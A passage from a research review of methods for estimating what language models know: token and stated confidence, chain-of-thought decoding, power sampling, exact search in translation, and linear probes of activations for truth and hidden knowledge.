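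Ma and colleagues did better on GSMHard by randomly switching off parts of the network and measuring how much the answer's probabilities changed. Their method kept ECE below 0.19 for every model, but it takes several extra runs, and they tuned it separately for each model and test.

Confidence along a path may also just reflect the path's length. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to sample 16 paths for each of 500 maths problems. Each path's confidence score was its lowest average confidence over any stretch of 2,048 tokens. For distinguishing right from wrong paths for the same problem, this score had an AUROC of 0.585 on MATH-500 and 0.625 on GSM8K, while preferring shorter paths scored 0.715 and 0.636. After Mallappa removed the part that length explained, the confidence score's AUROC fell to 0.486 and 0.520, which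 is about chance.

A longer path has more chances to contain a stretch of low confidence, so taking the minimum creates some of the link with length. But the plain average over the path also had no predictive value after controlling for length. The two studies are compatible because Ma and colleagues compared answers to different problems. Confidence along the path could help distinguish hard problems from easy ones without helping to choose between two solutions to the same problem.

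### Training and the kind of answer

Müller and colleagues measured the probabilities of the answer letters after reasoning and found that gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral models put nearly all the probability on one letter. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept their probabilities spread out and were often at least as well calibrated as the base models. The gpt-oss and Magistral models settled on an option early in their reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weighed several. These differences depended on the developer and not on model size, so Müller and colleagues suspect that training caused them, but the companies haven't published enough about their training to check.

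Training can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B's answers were completely saturated in Ma and colleagues' maths tests. The kind of answer probably also matters. A calculation normally ends by writing down the number, so the answer token just repeats it, whereas reasoning about four options can end with two still plausible. Welch and colleagues' results only partly fit this explanation. In the version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason, the answer token's PRR was 0.357 on a hard multiple-choice test, far above the 0.011 on maths. With prompted reasoning, the multiple-choice test had the lower PRR.

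A researcher can easily check for saturation by plotting the probabilities before using them. If they are all about 100%, rescaling may lower the expected calibration error (ECE) but can't show which answers were doubtful.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

If the answer token is saturated and repeated sampling costs too much, the stated number may be all that is left. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested what it measures. A model first answered a question and stated its confidence. Later, it saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it, so that a fictitious user would see it, or to say "I don't know". Nothing in the first stage mentioned that choice. Kumaran then calculated

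gap = AUROC for commitment − AUROC for correctness

The study covered four models that answered without reasoning and four that reasoned first. Across 46 combinations of model, test, prompt and confidence format, the average gap was +0.16 for stated confidence and about zero for token probabilities. In the models that didn't reason, token probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with AUROCs of 0.62–0.80 compared with 0.51–0.68 for stated confidence.

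A gap like this can appear even when stated confidence is an estimate of correctness. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 80%, of which eight are right, and ten at 60%, of which six are right. It commits to the first ten and withholds the others. Its confidence predicts commitment perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but its AUROC for correctness is only 0.62. The gap is +0.38, more than twice the average that Kumaran measured, because confidence fully determines which answers the model commits to but only partly predicts which are right.

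Kumaran recognised this problem and, for the models that didn't reason, removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict. The remainder still predicted commitment in all eight combinations of model and test, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither commitment nor correctness.

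That doesn't follow from the noisy-estimate account as the paper describes it. In that account, the model withholds an answer whenever its *noisy* confidence falls below a threshold, so the noise helps determine which answers it withholds. Since the noise is unrelated to the truth, the remainder should predict commitment but not correctness, as the test found. Kumaran's argument would work only if the noise affected the stated number but not the decision.

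In the reasoning models, the gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of 16 combinations. But Kumaran describes these models' answer tokens as heavily saturated, so token probability is a poor measure of the evidence behind an answer, and the further test is even weaker.

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's activations just after it had answered, before any mention of withholding answers. The probes predicted its later decision to give or withhold the answer with an AUROC of 0.94, and the answer's correctness with only 0.66. Pushing the activations in a direction associated with low stated confidence, but not with low token probability, made the model withhold more answers. This is good evidence that the stated number and the decision depend on a shared internal state. The difference between the two AUROCs is weaker evidence, because the decision depends only on the model and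 its prompt, while correctness also depends on facts the model may not have.

The design therefore supports the title if it is read as claiming that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will stand by an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. The stated confidence could still be the model's own poor estimate of whether it is right. Its link with later decisions counts in favour of treating it as a belief, because people also act on mistaken beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein's use requirement concerns whether a state guides what the model does.

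## Searching for answers that ordinary sampling misses

If a model rarely writes the right answer, that answer will get a low first-token probability and few votes across sampled paths. Gwern (2020), an essayist testing OpenAI's GPT-3, warned other users against concluding from such results that the model doesn't know the answer: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." In the essay *GPT 3*, Gwern argues that many failures come from a bad prompt or bad sampling settings, so critics should ask whether *any* prompt works. For example, OpenAI had reported below-chance scores for GPT-3 on a test of word meanings, and better prompts raised them above 70%.

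If a model gets a question wrong with 50 sensible prompts that work well on similar questions, it probably lacks the information. The failures can't prove this, because even 1,000 samples can miss an answer that researchers can read from the model's activations.

A right answer is evidence of knowledge only if it appears more often than it would by chance and the prompt didn't give it away. On a question with four options, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time. Gwern's essay describes a parity task where the answer was 0 or 1. GPT-3 gave each almost exactly 50%, however many worked examples the prompt contained. About half of its sampled answers would have been right, but the probabilities showed no sign that it had learned the task.

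### Ten first tokens instead of one

A researcher who keeps rewriting the prompt may also be adding information to it. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, kept the prompt fixed and searched among the model's own first tokens. They gave a base model each question in a plain "Q: ... A:" format and took its ten most likely first tokens. They continued each one greedily, which means always taking the most likely next token. They call this chain-of-thought decoding. These are some of the replies from Google's PaLM 2 when they asked whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year:

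| Rank of first token | Reply | Answer margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nicolas Cage was born in an odd year. | 0.117 |
| 2 | Even | 0.207 |
| 3 | Odd | 0.198 |
| 4 | 1964, an even year. | 0.949 |
| 8 | Cage was born in 1964, an even year. | 0.978 |

The model had stored the birth year, but its most likely opening led straight to a guess. To choose between the replies, Wang and Zhou used the margin in the last column. For each of the n tokens in the answer, they took the gap between the two most likely tokens at that position, then averaged the gaps:

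Δ = (1/n) Σ_t [p(top token at t) − p(runner-up at t)]

Choosing an answer by vote can miss a correct one that choosing by margin would find. One problem asked for the price of 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of that price. The correct total is $64. Four of the replies shown in the paper gave $60, each with a margin below 0.06. Only the reply that began with the tenth-ranked first token included a written calculation, which reached $64 with a margin of 0.994.

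The choice of score made a large difference to PaLM 2's accuracy:

| Choice of reply | 100 school maths problems | Even or odd birth year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy, no search | 44% | 57% |
| Most probable of the ten | 37% | 55% |
| Most probable per token | 51% | 57% |
| Largest answer margin | 72% | 95% |

I suspect the margin mostly detects whether a reply contains reasoning, not whether the model knows the answer. Of the replies chosen by margin for the 100 maths problems, 88% contained reasoning. After writing out a calculation, the model usually gives the final number a probability close to 1, so the margin is large even if the calculation is wrong. The margin should then be less useful when every reply contains reasoning. Consistent with this, when Wang and Zhou prompted PaLM 2 to reason on GSM8K, taking the reply with the largest margin got 78.6% right, while a plain vote got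 85.3%.

Prompting a model to reason can also work better than searching its possible replies for reasoning. PaLM 2 got 75.1% with a single greedy reply when prompted to reason, compared with 63.2% when the search covered ten first tokens without that prompt. For the smaller Mistral 7B, the search did better, at 25.1% compared with 17.5%. The search helped less on longer problems. When PaLM 2 had to keep track of a coin through two possible flips, the search raised its accuracy from 70% to 94%, but with four possible flips it raised accuracy only from 48% to 55%.

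### Openers that hardly matter, and one that does

Most post-trained models reason regardless of their first word, so there is less to gain from changing it. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* forced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to start its solutions to GSM8K problems with each of its 20 most likely first tokens. The top token had an average probability of 65.3% and led to the right answer 87.7% of the time. The twentieth had an average probability of about 0.0013% and still led to the right answer 85.4% of the time. Ordinary sampling would choose that token about once in 77,000 replies. Raising the temperature to 2 would increase its probability only to about 0.18% and make every later token more random too.

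The unlikely openers changed the solutions as well as the first words, so they are useful to developers who want variety during training. They recover little hidden ability, because the usual opener already works slightly better. In the base version of Gemma 4 31B, by contrast, accuracy fell as the openers became less likely.

A single opening word helps some base models a lot. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning (RL) and compared it with the original on 120 AIME problems. The base model solved 10.0% on an average try, and the trained model solved 19.3%. The trained model usually opened with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its score to 13.2%, about 35% of the gain from training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that RL changes a model's probabilities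 most at the opening tokens.

### Searching for probable texts

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, searched over whole replies. Their method, power sampling, aims to draw each complete text x with a probability proportional to its original probability raised to a power α:

p_α(x) = p(x)^α / Σ_x' p(x')^α

With α above 1, this sharpens the distribution, so likely texts gain probability and unlikely ones lose it. Lowering the temperature also sharpens the distribution, but it works on one token at a time, and the results can differ. Suppose that opener a leads to a single text with a probability of 0.4, and opener b leads to three texts with 0.2 each. With an exponent of 2, the openers get these probabilities:

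| | Opener a | Opener b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Sharpening the first token | 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Sharpening whole texts | 0.4² / (0.4² + 3 × 0.2²) = 0.57 | 0.43 |

Sharpening the first token makes b even more likely, although each text that follows b is only half as likely as the text that follows a. Karan and Du argue that sharpening whole texts suits reasoning because it steers the model away from openings that seem attractive but lead only to unlikely continuations.

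In the same example, if b's three texts are three ways of writing the same solution, their answer has a path-averaged probability of 60%, but power sampling cuts it to 43%. The method favours the answer with the most probable single text, which may not be the most probable answer. Its output is therefore no better as a measure of the model's confidence, even when it makes single replies more accurate.

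Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible texts, so Karan and Du used a standard approximation called the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm:

1. Write a block of 192 tokens.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
3. Replace the old text with the new one with probability A, given below.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then add the next block.

With Karan and Du's preferred exponent of 4,

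A = min{1, [p(new)⁴ · q(old | new)] / [p(old)⁴ · q(new | old)]}

where q(new | old) is the chance that step 2 turns the old text into the new one. The intractable sum cancels out because only the ratio of the two probabilities matters.

Karan and Du compared this with models trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems. These are the results on MATH-500:

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | RL training |
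| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

Without any training, power sampling came close to reinforcement learning for the two Qwen models. On programming problems, it beat the trained versions of both Qwen models and Phi. Its largest lead was 59.8 points for Phi, partly because training on maths had lowered that model's programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

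Much of the improvement came from low temperature alone, which requires no extra computation. Power sampling scored 3 to 8 points higher than low-temperature sampling on MATH-500, but generated nearly nine times as many tokens as a single reply.

A simple vote over several replies can compete with power sampling. In *Scalable Power Sampling*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) report that a vote over 16 replies from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 78.9% on MATH-500, higher than the original power sampler and slightly higher than the RL-trained model. With Qwen2.5-7B, the vote scored 67.0%, below power sampling's 70.6%.

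### Faster samplers and a harder test

Most of the 2026 work on power sampling tries to make it cheaper or better at exploring. Ji and colleagues avoid the repeated rewriting. They write a few trial continuations for each of several candidates and favour the candidates whose continuations are likely. With Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model they tested, this cut the time per problem from 4.1 minutes to 0.36. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, write several texts in parallel, and from time to time they copy the promising ones and drop the rest. With the two Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500, their method took about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary reply, compared with 18 to 28 times for the original sampler, and was about one point more accurate. (It still has to compute every parallel text, so it saves waiting time more than computation.)

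Other versions change where or how strongly the sampler searches. A different paper also called *Reasoning with Sampling* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) rewrites from points where the model suddenly becomes less certain about the next token. A random position is usually in the middle of a calculation, so rewriting from there rarely changes the overall approach. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) also concentrates the search on uncertain positions. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) improved on a fixed exponent of 4 by 2.8 to 6.6 points on MATH-500.

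It's less clear why these methods work. According to *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026), the samplers behave like a search for likely texts and are largely insensitive to the exponent, so their gains can't be attributed to the power distribution. In Ji and colleagues' method, for instance, the estimate for each candidate depends almost entirely on its single most likely trial continuation.

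In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested the original sampler on harder problems, using the same exponent and number of rewrites as Karan and Du:

| Problems | Model | Greedy | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | RL training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.8% | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B-Base | 74.6% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B-Base | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
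| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B-Base | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Base | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

Power sampling helped slightly on MATH-500 but didn't consistently help on AIME. Each AIME year has only 30 problems, so differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the trained models clearly did better. On all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, a variant that rewrote only from selected positions got 9.8%, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling. The gains on MATH-500 are smaller than Karan and Du's partly because Zhang and colleagues' ordinary samples already used a fairly low temperature of 0.6.

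They gave the 4B model eight tries at each of the 500 MATH-500 problems with each method. Ordinary sampling solved 408 problems at least once, and power sampling solved 400. Power sampling solved only two problems that ordinary sampling didn't, while ordinary sampling solved ten that power sampling didn't. Power sampling made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but found almost no answers that ordinary sampling missed.

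This doesn't rule out better samplers. Zhou and colleagues report gains on AIME 2026. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026), which lets parallel searches exchange texts, reports its largest gains on AIME problems. Zhang and colleagues didn't test either method.

### When the most probable text is empty

As the exponent grows, power sampling turns into a search for the single most probable text. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, completed such a search for 2,169 test sentences, using a neural network that translated English into German. Their program didn't have to check every possible translation. Extending a translation can only lower its probability, so the program could safely abandon any partial translation that was already less likely than the best complete one found so far.

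The most probable translation was an empty string for 51.8% of the sentences. Exact search, which always finds the most probable translation, scored 2.1 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. Beam search, which keeps only the ten best partial translations at each step, scored 30.3. It missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and its translations were usable because of those misses.

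An empty translation can be more probable than a good one because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a good translation has 20 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 60%, the whole text has a probability of 0.6²⁰, or about 0.004%. An empty translation needs only one token, the marker that ends the text. If the model gives that marker a probability of 0.01% at the start, the empty translation is more probable. This isn't evidence that the model believes the sentence has no German equivalent.

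Dividing the log-probability by length removed the bias towards short outputs. But on the sentences where Stahlberg and Byrne could test it, exact search still did slightly worse than ordinary beam search, so length was not the only problem with using probability as a score.

These were small translation models, and power sampling with an exponent of 4 doesn't favor probable text nearly as strongly. Karan and Du's power-sampled replies were a little longer than ordinary ones. But repetition can also make a text more probable without making it better, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. In Gwern's experiments, choosing the most probable of several GPT-3 samples made repetition worse, especially in poetry. In Zhang and colleagues' test on AIME, power sampling raised the share of replies that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%.

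### The selection problem

A search returns the answers that score highest, so when it finds a right answer, the knowledge may have come from the scoring method rather than the model. Suppose a model responds to the Mozart question by listing all 118 elements. A chemist could pick out the right answer, yttrium, but that would be evidence only of what the chemist knows.

The same thing happens when researchers count a problem as solved if any of several replies is right. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 10% of the AIME problems on an average try, and 30% at least once in 16 tries. That is good evidence that the model can produce those solutions, since random guesses would rarely hit the answer to an AIME problem. But a user without the answer key wouldn't know which of the 16 replies to trust. Selecting one reply from 16 can supply as much as log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information, and specifying the answer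 to a four-option question takes only 2.

A second model can supply the missing knowledge less visibly. Zhang and colleagues let the base model write, but used the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed only about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. When they kept the "Alright" opening but used the base model's own most likely token at those points, accuracy was only 14.7%, so the other 3.7 points depended on the trained model's choices. Even "Alright" was a hint from outside, because the researchers had learned from the trained model which word to force.

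Scores based on the model's own probabilities avoid this problem, but they can be high for poor answers. The answer margin tends to be higher for replies with reasoning, even when the reasoning is unsound, and whole-text probability can be high for repetitive or empty text. Searching for mutually consistent answers has a similar weakness, because false answers can also be consistent with each other.

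Researchers can reduce the risk by fixing the prompts, the score and the number of tries before they check any answers, then comparing the success rate with guessing. This works only for questions with an answer key. A researcher who tries one opener after another until the model argues for raising the retirement age has only confirmed that the model can write that argument.

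## Reading answers from a model's internal activations

Sampling and search can only find answers that the model generates. With a probe, a researcher can supply an answer, run the model on the question and answer together, and estimate from the activations whether the answer is right.

### How a linear probe works

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, describe the usual recipe. Researchers collect statements that they can label as true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya". They run each one through the model and save the activations from one layer at the last word, since only that position can draw on the whole statement. They then fit a small classifier to the activations and the labels. In a linear probe, the classifier is

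p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones, and leaves the language model unchanged. In an invented case with only two activations, h = (2, 1), w = (0.8, −0.4) and b = −0.3 give a sum of 0.9 and a probability of 71%.

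If the probe also works on new statements, the activations contain information that separates true statements from false ones, but the model may not use it. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who makes excellent forecasts of share prices by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend on what the uncle says, but he doesn't believe them, and he buys shares according to his own bad predictions. Showing that a model meets Herrmann and Levinstein's use requirement therefore takes an intervention on the activations as well as a successful probe.

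### Right answers that the model never wrote

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used probes to test whether models hold more facts than their outputs show. They asked post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B roughly 1,700 questions about who married whom, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which label represents a musician. Each question has one right answer, which is hard to guess. For each question, they sampled 1,000 direct answers at temperature 1 and added the true answer if it wasn't among them. Another language model marked the answers as right or wrong.

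They define knowledge of a fact as the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score:

K = (pairs ranked correctly) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe. If a probe gives a higher average K than every score based on outputs, the difference is called hidden knowledge. K resembles AUROC, but it compares answers to the same question, so a scoring method can't get a high K just by separating easy questions from hard ones.

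One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. These are Gemma's scores for all the candidates:

| Candidate | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "correct" when asked | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
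| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly, which counts as perfect knowledge. But it gave "Volvo Buses" less than 50% and "Volvo" only 8%, so used as a true-or-false classifier, it would have rejected every candidate. K measures whether the activations favour the right answer over the wrong ones, so it can be perfect even when nothing in the model amounts to confidence in the right answer.

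The probe's average K was higher than that of all three output-based scores for every model and every kind of question. It was higher than the best of them by 40% on average, by 57% for Gemma and by 14% for Llama. The best output-based score was always the probability of "correct" when the model was asked to judge a candidate answer. That is also a first-token probability, so a good part of what the models failed to write was available from the first-token probability on a different question.

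For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never written it. That share fell to 7.2% when counting only questions where no correct wording had come up and the model gave the true answer a probability below 1%.

This limits what sampling can recover, because a vote or a selection rule can only choose among answers the model has written. If an answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a run of 1,000 samples will miss it about 90% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it takes about 30,000 samples. Choosing the most likely token at each step gave the right answer to 21.2% of the questions. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, and it would have been 32.0% if the true answer had always been among the samples.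 The models answered without reasoning, so the limit applies to repeated *immediate* answers. Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning would recover some of the missing facts.

### Did the labels supply the knowledge?

The probe learned from 2,000 labelled questions of the same four kinds, so it could have picked up facts from the labels. Gekhman and colleagues removed every training question that was also in the test. For questions about marriage, they also made sure that nobody asked about in training was the answer to a test question, or the other way round, because knowing that A married B also tells you whom B married. Halving the training data hardly changed the probe's performance, which suggests that it wasn't learning facts from the labels.

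They also trained the probe only on questions that the model had answered correctly, and paired each right answer with a wrong one that the same model had produced at a high temperature. The probe therefore couldn't succeed by separating familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. Training on these questions also strengthens the 9% result, because the right answers in training were the ones the model was most likely to write. A probe that had only learned to detect likely answers would have ranked a never-sampled answer near the bottom.

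So the labels probably didn't supply the facts, but they may have trained the probe to recognise what a right answer *looks* like. Sampling at a high temperature can produce odd text, whereas the true answers the researchers added by hand are tidy names from a database. A probe that gives higher scores to tidy names would therefore tend to rank the true answers higher. Luck can also matter when there are few candidates. With four wrong answers, as in the Volvo example, random scores would put a newly added true answer first one time in five. Luck matters much less for the marriage questions, which averaged roughly 200 different candidates each.

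The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained on labelled examples, which the output-based scores did not use. Gekhman and colleagues say hidden knowledge exists only if the probe beats every possible output-based score, but they tested only three. A better prompt for judging candidates could shrink the 40% gap.

### How much the output already shows

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) argues that most so-called hidden knowledge is already in the output. The study asked models whether given answers were valid and subtracted the logit of "no" from the logit of "yes". Without any training, this difference ranked valid answers above invalid ones with an AUROC between 0.887 and 0.980. A probe raised the AUROC by 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but by only 0.008 for one with 8 billion. In the more usual set-up, where the models generate the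 answers, ten surface features of the answer text did at least as well as probes on new data, which makes the worry about tidy names more serious.

The models' yes-or-no answers were much worse than this ranking because their threshold was in the wrong place. Suppose the difference is usually 5 for valid answers and 3 for invalid ones. The model will say "yes" to both, but after subtracting 4 it will usually say "yes" only to the valid ones. One such correction fixed the models' answers. Across 90 combinations of model and prompt, the answers depended closely on the size of this offset, while the ranking hardly changed. The probability of a first token can therefore be very informative even when the token is useless as an answer.

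In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) reached a similar result for medical questions. Their probes ranked answers 6 to 11 AUROC points better than token entropy or agreement between samples did, but only as well as the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked to judge the same answer.

A misplaced threshold can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the candidates. For obscure facts, the output may rank answers less accurately than the activations allow. But Llama's gap was a quarter of Gemma's, so it isn't safe to assume that a given model has much knowledge that a well-chosen yes-or-no question wouldn't reveal.

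### Decoding the answer before reasoning starts

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used probes to predict which answer a model would give *after* reasoning. They tested five post-trained Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they took the activations at the colon. From 500 training examples per task, they calculated the average activations before an eventual "yes" and before an eventual "no", and used the difference as the probe:

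w = μ_yes − μ_no

The researchers shuffled which answer was option A, so the probe couldn't succeed by predicting a letter. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B. For the last two columns, they took 50 correct answers per task and replaced the model's reasoning with an ellipsis or with reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer.

| Task | Accuracy, no reasoning | Accuracy, reasoning | Probe AUROC | Changed by ellipsis | Changed by wrong reasoning |
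| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Plausible sports claims | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |

The probe worked best on tasks where reasoning didn't help, and worst on logic, where the model needed its reasoning to reach the answer. On anachronisms, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 even though the model was wrong about 12% of the time, so it must have predicted the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

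These early answers predicted the model's final answers when it was left to reason on its own, but misleading text could easily override them. When the model had to continue from misleading reasoning, it changed 70% of its answers about anachronisms.

To test whether the models use the direction w that the probe found, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the activations at every token after the prompt. This flipped answers more often than adding a random direction of the same size, especially in the larger models. An abstract of the same work, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, reports flips in over 50% of cases. That figure means little without the random-direction comparison, because a model too disrupted to do the task would flip about half its answers by guessing.

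When the steering worked, some models invented support for the new answer, such as the claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others stated correct premises and then drew the opposite conclusion. Cox and colleagues take both patterns as evidence that steering changed the answer without simply breaking the model. But in a random sample of 200 steered replies, an automated judge classified 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, so broken reasoning was the most common result. The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so, as Cox and colleagues acknowledge, it may have changed the answer token directly without changing any answer the model had already reached.

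The result was different for GPT-OSS-20B, a model trained to reason. A probe could still predict its answers about anachronisms before it reasoned, with an AUROC above 0.9, but steering along the probe's direction flipped barely more answers than steering in a random direction. There was therefore no sign that the final answers depended on what the probe detected.

Cox and colleagues don't report how often the probe's prediction differed from the model's own first-token answer. The closest evidence is their ellipsis test, which compares a forced answer with the answer after reasoning. The answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The 52% rate for sports is an exception, probably caused by a formatting problem. If the model had lost half its correct answers without reasoning, its accuracy could be at most about 54%, but it got 77.8% with a prompt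 designed for immediate answers.

### Forecasts that barely change with reasoning

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* measures how often a model's early and final answers agree, though it uses forced answers rather than probes. The study used a 32-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events, such as where a court hearing would take place. The model's forced early answer matched its most common answer after reasoning for 67% of the questions, and for 64% and 56% on two sets of questions from a different news source.

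Some of that is noise. In an 8-billion-parameter version of the forecaster, even separate runs with full reasoning often disagreed, and at most 66% of them gave the most common answer. Reasoning raised the larger model's accuracy by only 1.9 points. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time and ended in the same wrong answer 72% of the time. The description "largely settled before reasoning" fits these forecasts, but not problems that the model has to work out.

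The study's probes instead estimated whether a forecast by the smaller model would turn out to be right. They already had an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. A probe late in the reasoning scored 0.756, and the model's stated confidence scored 0.758, so in this case the stated confidence was as useful as the probe for ranking forecasts. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093, but it was trained on labelled outcomes, and rescaling the stated confidence with the same labels might have improved its calibration by a similar amount. In a test on competition maths that did include rescaling, one model's rescaled confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 compared with 0.143), although the probe ranked answers better.

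For two other models, the probes did outperform stated confidence at ranking forecasts, with AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.78 compared with 0.67 and 0.69. After the researchers removed cases where the answer or a probability was revealed in the reasoning, the advantage was clear only for the larger model.

A probe could predict whether the model will succeed, before the model has reasoned, without reading a belief about any particular answer. The forecaster was right 86–94% of the time when the news articles in its prompt contained the answer and about 30% of the time when they didn't, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting which prompts contain the answer. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites research that traces much of probes' reported accuracy to such patterns in the questions. It also cites a study in which predictors trained on several models' past answers did about as well as predictors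 built for one model, which is hard to explain if probes mainly read something private to each model.

### Truth and its look-alikes

The forecasting study calls its probes "lie detectors". Removing a news article sometimes changed the forecast but not the written reasoning, and in 78.5% of those cases the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast. Such probes can help find influences that the written reasoning leaves out, but leaving something out isn't the same as lying, and a lie detector would have to track what the model takes to be true.

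Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that probes reveal what a model believes. They trained probes on activations from Meta's LLaMA 30B for statements about several topics, then tested them on topics left out of the training. The probes labelled 81–83% of scientific statements correctly. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. This suggests that the probes often responded to familiar associations, such as the one between the earth and the sun, and not to the negation. Adding the original scientific statements and negated statements about companies to the training raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements only to 53–60%.

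They argue that more training data can't fully solve the problem. Researchers can only train on statements whose truth they are sure of, and such statements can't separate truth from closely related properties, such as wide acceptance.

A method called contrast-consistent search avoids labels by using pairs of statements, x⁺ and its negation x⁻. It looks for a probe that minimises

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

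The first term requires the two probabilities to sum to one, and the second rules out answering 50% to everything. But a probe that gives 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it makes both terms zero. Levinstein and Herrmann got roughly this result at one layer, where their probe gave plain sentences an average of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01, and was right 57% of the time.

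Later studies have weakened the objection about negation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that failures on negated statements depend more on the language model than on the probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on plain statements got negated ones almost perfectly backwards in early layers but handled them well in middle layers. The choice of layer can't be the whole explanation for the earlier result, since Levinstein and Herrmann used layers near the end of the network. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), negation didn't affect the probes but made the model's own probability of "true" less reliable.

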